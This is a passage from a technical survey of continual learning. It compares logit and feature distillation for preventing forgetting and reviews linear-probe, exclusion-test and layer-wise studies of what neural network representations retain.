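In a model with several input types and an ordinary classification head, output-level and representation-level distillation are again distinct. Chee, Hsu and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Continual Learning via Cross-Modality Adapters and Representation Alignment with Knowledge Preservation*, used both on the same model. On stored examples, their student matches the teacher's logits and the similarities between the combined features of each pair of examples. They trained on video clips with sound, in 28 classes that arrived four at a time, and kept at most 200 old clips. Forgetting is the average drop, in points, from each task's best earlier score.

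| Matched on stored examples | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.9 | 7.4 |
| Similarities | 89.4 | 6.8 |
| Logits | 90.8 | 4.0 |
| Both | 91.9 | 2.8 |

Matching logits cut forgetting by 3.4 to 4 points, and matching similarities cut it by about 1 point or less. All four versions included a contrastive loss that aligns sound and picture with their combined features. Without that loss, matching similarities still reduced forgetting slightly but lowered accuracy. The effects of matching similarities are about as large as the variation between class orders, while the effect of matching logits on forgetting is much larger. In this system, the output loss accounted for most of the reduction in forgetting, even though the similarity loss had ten times its weight.

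## Experiments that compare output and representation targets side by side

The ablations of PODNet and Co2L mostly compare one feature loss with another, inside methods designed around feature losses. Testing whether outputs or features make the better target requires changing the target while keeping the model, the data and the rest of the training fixed. Such experiments are rare in continual learning and more common in ordinary teacher-to-student distillation. In ordinary distillation, however, the student is usually a smaller network with its own starting weights, so the loss has to build features that the student lacks, whereas in continual learning the student starts with the teacher's features and the loss only has to preserve them.

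### Retention in continual learners

An early and unusually wide comparison comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in masked words, and trained it on research papers from biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order. At each new field they froze a copy of the model as the teacher. They also stored 100,000 old text examples and replayed a batch of them every ten steps. To the masked-word loss they added one of these distillation losses, on both new and stored text:

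- Logits: the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.
- Features: the squared distance between the two models' vectors for each word, taken just before the prediction head.
- Similarities: Co2L's loss, applied to the similarities between sentences in a batch. A variant compares each sentence with a long queue of other sentences.
- Queue similarities and logits together.

After the last field, they fine-tuned the final model on two labelled tasks from each field. Fine-tuning adds a new head and lets the model's weights adjust, so the scores depend on how useful the model still is as a starting point, not on whether its old head works. One would expect feature matching to do well on this test. The table shows the average F1 score across each field's two tasks.

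| Distillation target | Biomedicine (oldest) | Computer science | Physics (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without replay | 80.8 | 77.1 | 71.1 |
| None, with replay | 81.4 | 77.1 | 69.5 |
| Logits | 82.3 | 77.8 | 68.0 |
| Features | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.9 |
| Similarities within a batch | 81.1 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| Similarities with a queue | 81.6 | 75.8 | 70.1 |
| Queue similarities and logits | 82.4 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

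On biomedicine, the two losses that included logits scored about a point above replay alone, and feature matching scored slightly below it. The other two columns are less reliable because one task in each varied by several points between runs, but masked-word prediction shows the same trade-off. With logit matching, the model retained more of biomedicine, the oldest field, but learned less of physics, the newest. Feature matching made little difference to either. On biomedical text, the log perplexity (lower is better) was 1.39 with logit matching, 1.68 with feature matching and 1.65 with no protection. On physics text, the figures were 1.46, 1.39 and 1.38.

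In a second experiment, on tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020, similarities had an advantage. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the final model on 2016 tweets to predict hashtags and tested it on 2020 tweets. The ranking score was 52.1 with batch similarities, 50.9 with logits, 50.4 with features and 49.9 with no protection. When the training and test tweets came from the same year, logits did as well as similarities or slightly better. The similarity losses were combined with a contrastive objective that the logit loss lacked, so the target may not explain the whole difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that the best kind of distillation is "highly task-dependent".

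Contrastive learners such as Co2L have no classification head while they learn features, so the choice is between different feature targets. In *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting*, Tang, Wang and Chen (2025) propose GPLASC, which reserves a separate region of the unit sphere for each task before training starts, with the centres as far apart as possible. One loss pulls a task's average feature towards its centre, and another keeps the task's classes inside the region. Co2L's relational loss would let all the old features rotate together, which could carry them into a region reserved for a later task. To prevent this, GPLASC also penalises the squared distance between the teacher's and student's features on stored images.

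The experiment compared several kinds of distillation on CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes, with 200 stored images. Matching similarities worked well on its own, and matching both similarities and feature vectors worked best. This fits Cha and colleagues' finding that squared error alone was a poor substitute for similarities in Co2L. With the reserved regions in place, adding the squared error to Co2L's loss raised class-incremental accuracy from 67.3% to 70.6%. Without the regions, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 67.9%, but the 65.6% figure comes from earlier publications, so different code may account for part of that gain. The experiment changes the layer as well as the target, because the added loss acts on the encoder's features while Co2L's similarities come from the projector. It includes no loss on outputs.

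### The inputs on which two models agree

The effects of matching outputs can vary greatly with the images used. Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logit matching throughout and varied the images in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*. Their student learns without labels from separately trained teachers, one at a time, and cannot go back to earlier ones.

The classes were the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. Each category contains five narrower classes, which gave five groups of images with the same labels but different contents. Every teacher was trained on group 0 and one other group. The student was trained on either group 0 alone or group 0 together with group 4, which no teacher had been trained on. The table gives the student's accuracy on each group, in percent, after one pass through the data per teacher.

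| Latest teacher's groups | Images the student saw | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 93.3 | 37.8 | 45.3 | 36.9 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 | 96.4 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 96.4 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 46.6 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 and 4 | 95.7 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 77.8 |

Although the student never saw an image from group 1, adding images from the unfamiliar group 4 raised its accuracy on group 1 from 37.8% to 77.2%, because the first teacher's outputs on group 4 contained information about group 1. Hinton and colleagues' small model had similarly learned about the digit 3 from other digits. Michel and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images help because the teacher classifies them less confidently, so its probabilities contain more information. Learning from the second teacher then erased most of the gain, lowering accuracy on group 1 to 43.3%.

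The size of the effect depends on the kind of outside image. In longer runs, the final average over groups 0 to 3 was 61.9% with group 0 alone, 71.4% with group 4 added, 67.0% with photographs of birds and 59.8% with handwritten digits. The result for digits shows that extra data alone does not produce the effect. The effect also appeared in a much smaller student, whose average rose from 59.0% to 68.7% when group 4 was added, so the teacher and student do not need to share starting weights.

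To limit this forgetting, Michel and colleagues also trained the student to match the outputs of its previous checkpoint, but only on the outside images. Final accuracy on group 1 rose from 48.6% to 70.7%, but accuracy on the latest teacher's group fell from 84.8% to 73.7%. The average over the four groups rose by nearly five points. On DomainNet, a harder collection of photographs, drawings and paintings, matching the checkpoint on all the images worked slightly better than matching it on the outside images alone.

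They left out feature matching because it depends on the two architectures, takes more computation and needs access to the teacher's internals. It remains untested whether matching features on outside images would transfer as much, or whether the student would retain more of it after learning from the next teacher. Their results show that a fair comparison must use the same inputs for both targets. If one method matches outputs on new-task images and another matches features on stored images, the difference in their results could come entirely from the images.

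### Students that have to build their features

In ordinary distillation, most methods that match features keep the losses on the outputs as well:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + L_{\text{KL}} + \sum_{(i,j)} L_{\text{feat}}(h^{(i)}_{\text{teacher}}, h^{(j)}_{\text{student}})$$

The sum runs over pairs of matched layers. In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first two terms limit what the student learns, because a few class scores carry less detail than thousands of activations. They removed the KL term and stopped the gradient of the label loss at the last matched layer. The backbone, meaning the layers up to that point, then learned only from features, while the classifier on top learned from the labels.

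In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with four pairs of image networks, the method outperformed seven existing methods by up to 15% in accuracy. The advantage was largest on Tiny-ImageNet. Giving the other methods almost five times as many passes through the data did not close the gap for the three convolutional pairs retested.

The result depends heavily on which teacher layers the student matches. The usual choice is the last layer of each stage, just before the network shrinks its grid of activations. With those layers and no output losses, training failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases. Cooper and colleagues instead chose the four layers with the highest value of

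$$Q = S + \sqrt{I\,E}$$

where $S$ measures how well a layer separates the classes, $I$ how much variety it keeps within each class, and $E$ how compactly it stores that variety. Once the output losses were back, the choice of layers mattered less. Output losses therefore seem to protect a student from badly chosen feature targets, at some cost when the targets are good. In two cases the usual layers did even better than the ones $Q$ selected, so the formula leaves room for improvement.

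This recipe cannot work unchanged in continual learning. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher has a feature loss of zero, so a backbone trained on that loss alone would never change or learn features for the new task. The experiment also removes both the label loss and the teacher's outputs from the backbone's training, so it tests more than the choice of distillation target.

*DistillLens* combines the two kinds of target. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, match intermediate layers of language models, but first turn each layer's features into probabilities over the vocabulary. They do this by applying the model's final output matrix $W_U$ early, a technique from 2020 known as the logit lens:

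$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{(\ell)})$$

The three-feature example from earlier shows how the projection changes the squared error. If the teacher's features are $(2,1,5)$, students with features $(2,1,4)$ and $(1,1,5)$ both have a squared error of 1. The first student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, while the second changes them from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.5 each. After the projection, only the second student's error counts toward the loss. The first student's error may still do harm, depending on how later layers use the third feature.

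To compare the projected probabilities, Dhakal and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the teacher's $p$ and the student's $q$ lie from their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)\right]$$

The loss penalises a student for overrating unlikely tokens, which ordinary KL divergence penalises only lightly, as well as for underrating likely ones. The training objective adds this loss, averaged over the matched layers, to a loss on the final outputs.

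Dhakal and colleagues trained the students to follow instructions and scored their answers by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers. When they distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million, DistillLens averaged 21.1 and standard output distillation averaged 17.7. Not all of that 3.4-point gap comes from the intermediate layers, because DistillLens also reverses the KL divergence on the final outputs, which by itself suits this kind of task. Distilling Llama-7B into the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama gives a fairer estimate of the layers' effect. DistillLens scored 25.5, and the best method that matched only final outputs, using the KL divergence in both directions, scored 24.6. Adding the intermediate loss improved every output loss they combined it with.

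### When the test itself uses the features

If a teacher's advantage lies in its features, feature matching seems the obvious way to pass it on. In one experiment it passed on less than logit matching did. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, trained small networks to recognise which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to. A network operator also needs to detect connections that belong to none of them. One detector, the energy score, uses the logits. Another computes the Mahalanobis distance from the last features $h$ to the nearest class average:

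$$d(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. Dividing by that variation gives a small deviation more weight in directions where features vary little.

Abbasi scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unknown connection as more unusual than a random known one. A teacher made of five networks beat a small network trained without a teacher by 0.073 on the Mahalanobis detector and tied with it on the energy score. Two students learned from the same one of those five networks. One matched that network's logits at $T=4$, and the other matched the similarities between its features for the connections in a batch. The table gives each student's AUROC relative to a student with no teacher. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance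 to the tenth-closest training example in feature space.

| Target | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | +0.078 | +0.027 | −0.030 |
| Feature similarities | +0.014 | +0.018 | +0.003 |

The student that matched similarities performed almost the same as one trained without a teacher. It gained little on the feature-based detectors and avoided the drop in performance on the energy score.

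One possible cause is the weight of the feature loss. Abbasi fixed it at 100 and never tuned it, because the tuning budget had run out before this experiment. The feature loss had some effect, since the student's total training loss ended at 0.257, compared with 0.182 for a student without it. But that does not show that 100 was close to the best weight.

The other possible explanation is that the loss does not fully constrain the features. The loss puts the features of a batch into a matrix $F$, with one row per connection, computes $FF^{\top}$, scales each row to length one and compares the result with the same matrix computed from the teacher's features. Like Co2L's loss, it does not change when the features are rotated. Abbasi suggests that the student could therefore reproduce the teacher's similarities while placing the classes differently in feature space, and that the detector depends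 on their absolute positions.

Rotation alone can't explain this result, though. The detector uses averages and variation fitted to each network's own features, so rotating the features leaves every distance unchanged. An imperfect match explains the result better. Suppose four known connections have the features $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$, where the first number separates two services. If the student sets the second number to zero, each entry of the scaled similarity matrix changes by only 0.005. But an unknown connection at $(10,5)$, which was five standard deviations from the nearest class average along the second dimension, now falls exactly on that average. Like CKA, a loss on similarities gives more weight to the directions of greatest variation, while the Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its normal variation. The student also had 128 features to the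 teacher's 600, so an exact match was generally impossible.

Abbasi concedes that a single untuned setting cannot show whether feature distillation fails or the weight was wrong. The comparison covered only one of the study's three training periods, and Abbasi added it after seeing the main results. It tested one relational loss, not direct matching of feature vectors.

Better features after logit matching don't prove that the student copied the teacher's features. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to the other classes and needs no teacher, improved the Mahalanobis detector by 0.011 more than logit matching from the full five-network teacher did. Other evidence suggests that students do learn something specific to their teacher. Abbasi distilled students from two networks that differed only in their random starting point, and each student's energy scores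 followed its own teacher's more closely than the other teacher's. This difference did not appear when a student learned only the teacher's top answers.

### Tuning, stored data and the choice of measure

The number of outputs does not explain the results on its own. Output matching worked well with rich outputs, both for RoBERTa, which has about 50,000 possible tokens, and for the traffic classifier at a temperature that softened its probabilities. But Cooper and colleagues found the largest advantage for features on the dataset with the most classes. The experiments also treated the targets unequally.

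Jin and colleagues tuned their distillation weights and settled on 1.0 for logits and 0.1 for every other target. Because the losses have different scales, the smaller weights don't by themselves show that feature matching was too weak. However, they chose the weights by masked-word prediction, which logit matching preserves directly, and then judged the models on fine-tuned tasks. Weights chosen for those tasks might have suited feature matching better. Cooper and colleagues' formula had the opposite advantage, because they chose it after preliminary experiments with their own method, while most of the competing feature methods used standard layers.

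Logit matching also used more computation in Jin and colleagues' main experiment, taking 50% more passes through the network than replay alone. When they distilled less often so that the two methods used similar amounts of computation, logit matching no longer did better than replay.

Which method scores higher can depend on the dataset and the amount of stored data. Tang and colleagues compare their method, GPLASC, applied to Co2L, with DER, a simpler form of DER++ that also replays stored logits. On CIFAR-100, GPLASC scored 32.5% and DER 31.2% with 200 stored images, but DER led by 41.4% to 40.1% with 500. On CIFAR-10, GPLASC led by at least five points with either number of stored images. The methods differ in many ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the distillation target.

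Accuracy can fail to show the effect of the target. In Abbasi's experiment, the student that matched similarities and the student without a teacher both classified 94.1% of known connections correctly. When Abbasi tuned logit matching for classification performance, the best temperature was 1, but the student then gained nothing on the Mahalanobis detector because the teacher's probabilities were nearly the same as the labels. At $T=4$, the student gained 0.076 on the detector and lost 1.6 points of F1 on the known services. Choosing the temperature by classification performance alone would therefore have missed the benefit to the features from matching outputs.

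## Linear-probe studies of what the representation forgets

Researchers who used linear probes on continual learners have disagreed about whether representations forget much. They disagree mostly about the right baseline for a probe's score.

### How much a new head recovers

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes, one after another, and tested it in the task-incremental setting. Its accuracy on the first group was about 82% just after it learned that group. The table gives percent accuracies after training on the tenth group.

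| | First group, old head | First group, probe | All groups, own heads | All groups, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.8 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 70.8 |
| LwF | 36.2 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 73.4 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

In the network trained without protection, a linear probe recovered most of the accuracy that the old head had lost, so much of the forgetting was a mismatch between the head and the features. On the first group, LwF's accuracy was 15 points higher than the unprotected network's with the old head, but only 5 points higher with the probe.

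LwF trains the old head to keep its outputs, yet that head scored 36.2%, while a probe on the same features scored 70.1%. Part of the gap may be because LwF trains the head to keep those outputs only on new images. The implementation probably matters too, since LwF nearly matched joint training in van de Ven and colleagues' task-incremental test on the same photographs.

Davari and colleagues trained a network without distillation or replay, using the symmetric form of the supervised contrastive loss that Co2L modifies. Its probe accuracy on the first group initially dropped, then held steady or rose, and overtook that of LwF. On a sequence of 200 five-class tasks, it also overtook replay with five images per class, while ordinary training without protection against forgetting caught up with LwF.

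Output matching doesn't always help the features. In an online version of the CIFAR-100 test, where the network sees each image only once, LwF's probe accuracy on the first group was 29.5%, compared with 39.8% for the unprotected network, although the averages over all groups were almost equal.

Davari and colleagues concluded that in many common settings the representations of unprotected networks "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

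### Forgetting relative to what the network learned

A probe can score well on a task the network has never seen, because features learned for other images are often useful. Hess and colleagues therefore measured how much of the improvement from training on a task later disappeared.

The study split MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. It trained an 18-layer network from random weights on 19 of the tasks in turn and held out the remaining one. It repeated the experiment with five random splits.

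Let $a_{\text{before}}$, $a_{\text{after}}$ and $a_{\text{later}}$ be the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, just after, and several tasks later, measured with either the old head or a new probe. The usual measure of forgetting is the drop $a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}$. Relative forgetting divides this by the gain from learning the task:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

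It is 0 if the whole gain survives and 1 if accuracy returns to its level before the task. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Before the task | Just after | Several tasks later | Drop | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old head | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.66 = 0.91 |
| Probe | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.15 = 0.87 |

The head's accuracy drops more than four times as much as the probe's, but both lose about nine tenths of the accuracy they gained from training on the task. The head starts at 0.20, which is chance for five classes, while the probe starts much higher because earlier tasks have already produced useful features.

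In the unprotected network, the features lost almost all of each task's gain within a few more tasks, about as completely as the outputs did. The exceptions were the first few tasks, especially the first, for which the probe's relative forgetting levelled off well below 1.

Relative forgetting becomes unreliable when the gain is small. If training on a task raises probe accuracy by only two points, a chance fluctuation of one point changes the result by 0.5. Hess and colleagues saw such unstable curves with the self-supervised method Barlow Twins, which gained little from any single task.

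### The exclusion test

The early tasks might have survived because the network remembered them, or because later tasks taught the same things again. To tell these apart, Hess and colleagues trained a second network $f^{-j}$ on the same sequence with task $j$ left out, and subtracted its probe accuracy on that task from the full network's:

$$\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j} = \mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,j} - \mathrm{LP}^{f^{-j}}_{i,j}$$

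Here $\mathrm{LP}_{i,j}$ is a network's probe accuracy on task $j$ after task $i$ in the sequence. The second network was not trained on task $j$, so a positive difference reflects knowledge that only training on that task provided.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training on it | 0.234 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 0.132 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.153 |
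| At the end of the sequence | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The average advantage fell from 0.154 to 0.010, about 7% of its original size. All nine final values are positive, so a faint trace may remain, but most are no larger than their standard errors. The full network also trained on one more task than its counterpart, which alone could slightly improve its features.

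The first task shows the effect most clearly. Its advantage was the largest at the start and the smallest at the end, so the knowledge that survived from it seemed to be what the other 18 tasks could also supply.

These results don't contradict Davari and colleagues' measurements. A new head can often do an old task well, but it may do no better than a new head on a network that never trained on that task. Probe accuracy is enough for someone who wants to restore an old classifier and still has some labelled data, but a claim about what the network remembers also requires that comparison.

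*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods for removing a class from a trained network, provides a baseline for how well a linear probe can identify a class the network was not trained on. A network retrained without one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes never predicted that class, but a linear probe on its features still identified 45.1% of the images in it. Trivedi and Melwani had no such baseline for the recovery they measured.

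Hess and colleagues also ran the exclusion test with the supervised contrastive loss and with Barlow Twins. In both cases, having trained on a task gave almost no advantage by the end. Hess and colleagues suggest that Barlow Twins appears to forget less because its features are more alike across tasks, so later training keeps refreshing them. This could also explain the steady curves that Davari and colleagues found for contrastive training, although in Hess and colleagues' experiments the contrastive network had lower probe accuracy than one trained with an ordinary classification loss.

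### A baseline that keeps every feature

Losing features might not matter if they were useful only for the old task. To test whether they were, Hess and colleagues measured knowledge accumulation, which is how much the features improve for a task outside the training sequence. They compared probe accuracy on this held-out task between the network at the end of training and a network with random weights.

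Their reference was an ensemble of copies of the network saved after each task, which can't forget. Hess, Jha and colleagues used the same kind of reference in 2026. Joint training is less suitable, because a network that sees all the classes together can also learn features that distinguish classes from different tasks.

After the first task, probe accuracy on the held-out task rose by 27.4% for the ensemble and by 9.3% for the single network. The ensemble's longer feature vector explains little of this difference. When Hess and colleagues compressed that vector to the length of a single network's, keeping the directions of greatest variation, the ensemble did slightly worse but still clearly better than the single network. So the forgotten features would have helped with new tasks too.

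### LwF against replay and weight protection

Hess and colleagues then tested four methods for reducing forgetting: LwF, replay, Memory Aware Synapses (which penalises changes to weights that strongly affect the output) and PackNet (which reserves a separate subset of the weights for each task). They also tested replay with larger stores and a version of replay that matches stored logits.

| | Probe accuracy just after each task | Gain on the held-out task |
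|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.860 | 0.249 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 0.815 | 0.247 |
| Replay, 20 images per class, with logits | 0.826 | 0.271 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 0.821 | 0.309 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.792 | 0.259 |
| PackNet | 0.792 | 0.195 |
| LwF | 0.852 | 0.321 |
| Ensemble | 0.864 | 0.365 |

LwF came closest to the ensemble and stored no old images. Its gain of 0.321 closed about 62% of the gap between the unprotected network and the ensemble. Replay with 20 images per class gained no more than the unprotected network, and even with 100 images per class it only matched LwF, given standard errors of about 0.02.

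LwF also learned each new task almost as well as the unprotected network, while the other methods scored four to seven points below that network. LwF had lower relative forgetting than replay or Memory Aware Synapses. In the exclusion test on the sixth task, only LwF of these three clearly kept information specific to that task. PackNet forgot nothing, but its features transferred poorly, probably because each task had its own subset of weights.

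This is the strongest evidence that matching outputs can protect the representation, even though a network can change internally in many ways without changing its outputs. But the comparison included no representation-level loss, so we can't tell from it whether PODNet's pooled loss or CaSSLe's predictor would have kept more. LwF also didn't prevent feature forgetting, since its features lost at least as large a share of their gains as its outputs did for every task but the first.

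### Probe studies from 2025 and 2026

Hess and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of distillation in separate experiments. They randomly divided a 100-class subset of ImageNet into four parts, each containing all the classes, so only the images changed between stages. They tested LwF with supervised training and CaSSLe with self-supervised training using Barlow Twins.

| Probe accuracy after four stages | With labels | Barlow Twins |
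|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.27 | 69.25 |
| Distillation | 79.93 (LwF) | 72.07 (CaSSLe) |
| Ensemble | 80.55 | 71.25 |
| Training on all data so far | 82.75 | 73.50 |

LwF closed 73% of the gap to the ensemble, and CaSSLe slightly outperformed the ensemble. This is possible because the ensemble consists of copies of an unprotected network, which had already forgotten some useful features before each new stage began. The results show that each kind of distillation can recover most of what a network would otherwise lose, at least when the classes stay the same. They don't show that feature matching works better, because the two columns also differ in their training loss and in whether they use labels.

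Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, examined how the features change under LwF. They fitted a linear map from the student's current features back to the ones it had when it learned the task:

$$\min_{A,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A h_{\text{now}} + c - h_{\text{then}} \rVert^2$$

A linear map from the current features to the earlier ones was fitted on the old task's training images, then tested by giving the mapped features to a probe trained on the earlier features. If the old probe works again, the features have changed in a mostly linear way.

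With LwF, the map restored nearly all of the probe's accuracy, even after ten groups of Tiny-ImageNet classes. With DER++ or no protection, it restored less as tasks accumulated. Before the mapping, the probe was more accurate with DER++ than with LwF, so DER++ kept the features more readable in their original form, while LwF changed them in ways that were easier to reverse. LwF thus came close to the condition that Carta and colleagues' projection loss imposes directly, although it applies no loss to the features.

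Filus and colleagues examined the features in finer detail with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these units respond to a recurring visual pattern. After a classifier trained with LwF had learned two groups of Tiny-ImageNet classes, some of the first group's patterns seemed to have disappeared, but the linear map recovered almost all of them.

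These results have two limitations. The study did not include a comparison network that was never trained on the old task, so general features may account for some of the recovery. On the ten-group sequence, LwF learned each group less well than DER++ did, so it had less to forget.

Replay looks better when forgetting is measured as the absolute drop in probe accuracy since the network learned each task. Using this measure, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found in *Heads collapse, features stay* that a small store of old images was enough to keep old classes linearly separable, while the old head needed a much larger store to keep working. However, a method that learns less in the first place has less accuracy to lose. Replay did learn less in Hess and colleagues' comparison, which may be why it looks protective in one study and ineffective in the other.

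Results for pretrained networks also conflict. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that these networks lost almost no separability, even with little replay. But when Hess and colleagues started from weights trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network quickly lost much of its initial generality. They suggest that once training has overwritten such broad features, tasks of five classes can't restore them.

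### Possible reasons for LwF's result

No experiment has isolated why LwF kept more than its rivals, so the explanations here are inferences.

One possibility is that many old heads together constrain a large part of the feature space. Matching the probabilities of one five-class head constrains at most four directions. By the last MiniImageNet task, LwF had 18 old heads to match, which could constrain up to 72 of the network's 512 feature directions.

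That leaves at least 440 directions free, but the network may hardly use them. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that after long training with a separate head for each task, the features for $n$ tasks of $K$ classes occupy at most $n(K-1)$ dimensions, which is also 72 for 18 tasks of five classes. If the features had reached this state, matching all the old heads could have protected nearly every direction that the old tasks used.

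*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network and shows that each output added for a new task leaves fewer directions in which the new task's gradient does not affect old features. Through its probabilities, a new five-class head can affect features along at most four independent directions, compared with up to 99 for a 100-class head. Hess and colleagues' small tasks may therefore have suited LwF.

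If the number of heads mattered most, LwF should do especially well in long sequences. In Davari and colleagues' sequence of 200 tasks, the old heads could have constrained up to 796 directions, more than the 512 features of a standard 18-layer network, but the unprotected network still caught up with LwF on the first task. LwF's small matching errors may have accumulated over 199 changes of teacher. It is equally possible that training on the other tasks gave the unprotected network whatever the first task required. An exclusion test on that sequence could distinguish between these explanations.

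The number of images may matter as well. Each MiniImageNet task has 2,500 training images, and LwF matches the outputs of every old head on all of them. Replay with 20 images per class had at most 1,800 old images by the last task, and matching logits on them raised the gain on the held-out task only from 0.247 to 0.271. Matching outputs on a few old images apparently improves the features less than matching them on many new ones, though the two methods also differed in how well they learned each task.

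In the 2026 experiments by Hess and colleagues, LwF seems to have helped the network keep old features rather than learn better ones at each stage. The ensemble built from copies of a network trained with LwF was no better than the one built from unprotected copies. If LwF had led the network to learn better features, its ensemble should have performed better.

### What linear probes miss

A linear probe can't read information that the features encode nonlinearly. Checks for such information have found little so far. Hess and colleagues repeated their main tests with a classifier that votes among the 20 nearest training images, and saw the same trends at lower accuracies. Filus and colleagues replaced their linear map with a simple nonlinear one and found no significant improvement. A more powerful decoder might still find more, but it could also learn the old task by itself, so its success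 would be weaker evidence of what the features retain.

Most of these studies also probe only the last layer. Information missing from that layer can still be present in earlier ones. Using probes, Trivedi and Melwani recovered more information about the first task from early layers than from the last one.

A further limitation is that a probe shows what an outside classifier can read, and the network itself may not be able to use it. Masip and colleagues describe each feature as a vector $\phi_i$ in a layer's activations, and measure how much of the layer it has to itself:

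$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

Suppose a layer encodes two features as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with a capacity $C_i$ of 1. If training turns the second vector to $(0.71, 0.71)$, the first feature's capacity falls to 0.67. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.33. A later layer that still reads along $(1,0)$ now gets a weak signal mixed with the other feature. But a newly trained probe could learn weights that cancel the mixture exactly, so its accuracy need not fall. Noise in the activations would make the weakened first feature harder to recover.

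*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small synthetic network trained with replay, features that were both weak and heavily overlapping faded the most. Strong features resisted fading even when they overlapped. A probe for broad classes may rely on the strong features and miss the loss of the weak ones.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar to test whether a network still uses a representation. Each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols, with the expansion repeated over four levels. The researchers then continued training the models on text that used only three of the six pairs.

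The models soon stopped producing the deleted pairs. But when a deleted pair appeared earlier in the text, the models still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. The representations of the deleted pairs drifted away from those of the permitted ones only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

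Features survived much longer here than in Hess and colleagues' image networks. One likely reason is that the restricted text contained nothing new to learn, so no new task pushed the features to change. Luo and colleagues attribute the late loss of features to accumulated noise in the weight updates. Consistent with this, the time before the loss began grew with the inverse square of the learning rate, so halving the rate would make the features last about four times as long. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss, but Luo and colleagues did not test distillation.

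## Layer-by-layer measurements of internal change

Most linear-probe studies examine only the last layer, so they can't show where in the network a change began. Anyone using a feature loss needs to know where, because the loss has to be applied to particular layers. For example, Less-Forget constrains only the final features, while PODNet also constrains intermediate ones.

### Four ways to locate a change

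After a network has learned task 1 and then task 2, researchers use four methods to find which layers account for the drop in performance on task 1.

| Method | Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pass the same task 1 images through the network before and after task 2, and compare each layer's features, often with CKA | How much the features at that layer changed |
| Freezing | Hold the first layers fixed while the network learns task 2 | Whether task 2 needs those layers to change |
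| Resetting | Return some layers' weights to their values before task 2 | How much of the lost accuracy those weights explain |
| Retraining above | Fix the layers up to some point and retrain everything above it on old data | How much usable information remains at that point |

Comparing features doesn't identify which weights caused a change. If training alters only the first layer's weights, the features of every later layer can also change, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. Resetting layers to their old weights isolates the weights, but it combines old and new layers that never trained together, so a poor result may only reflect the mismatch.

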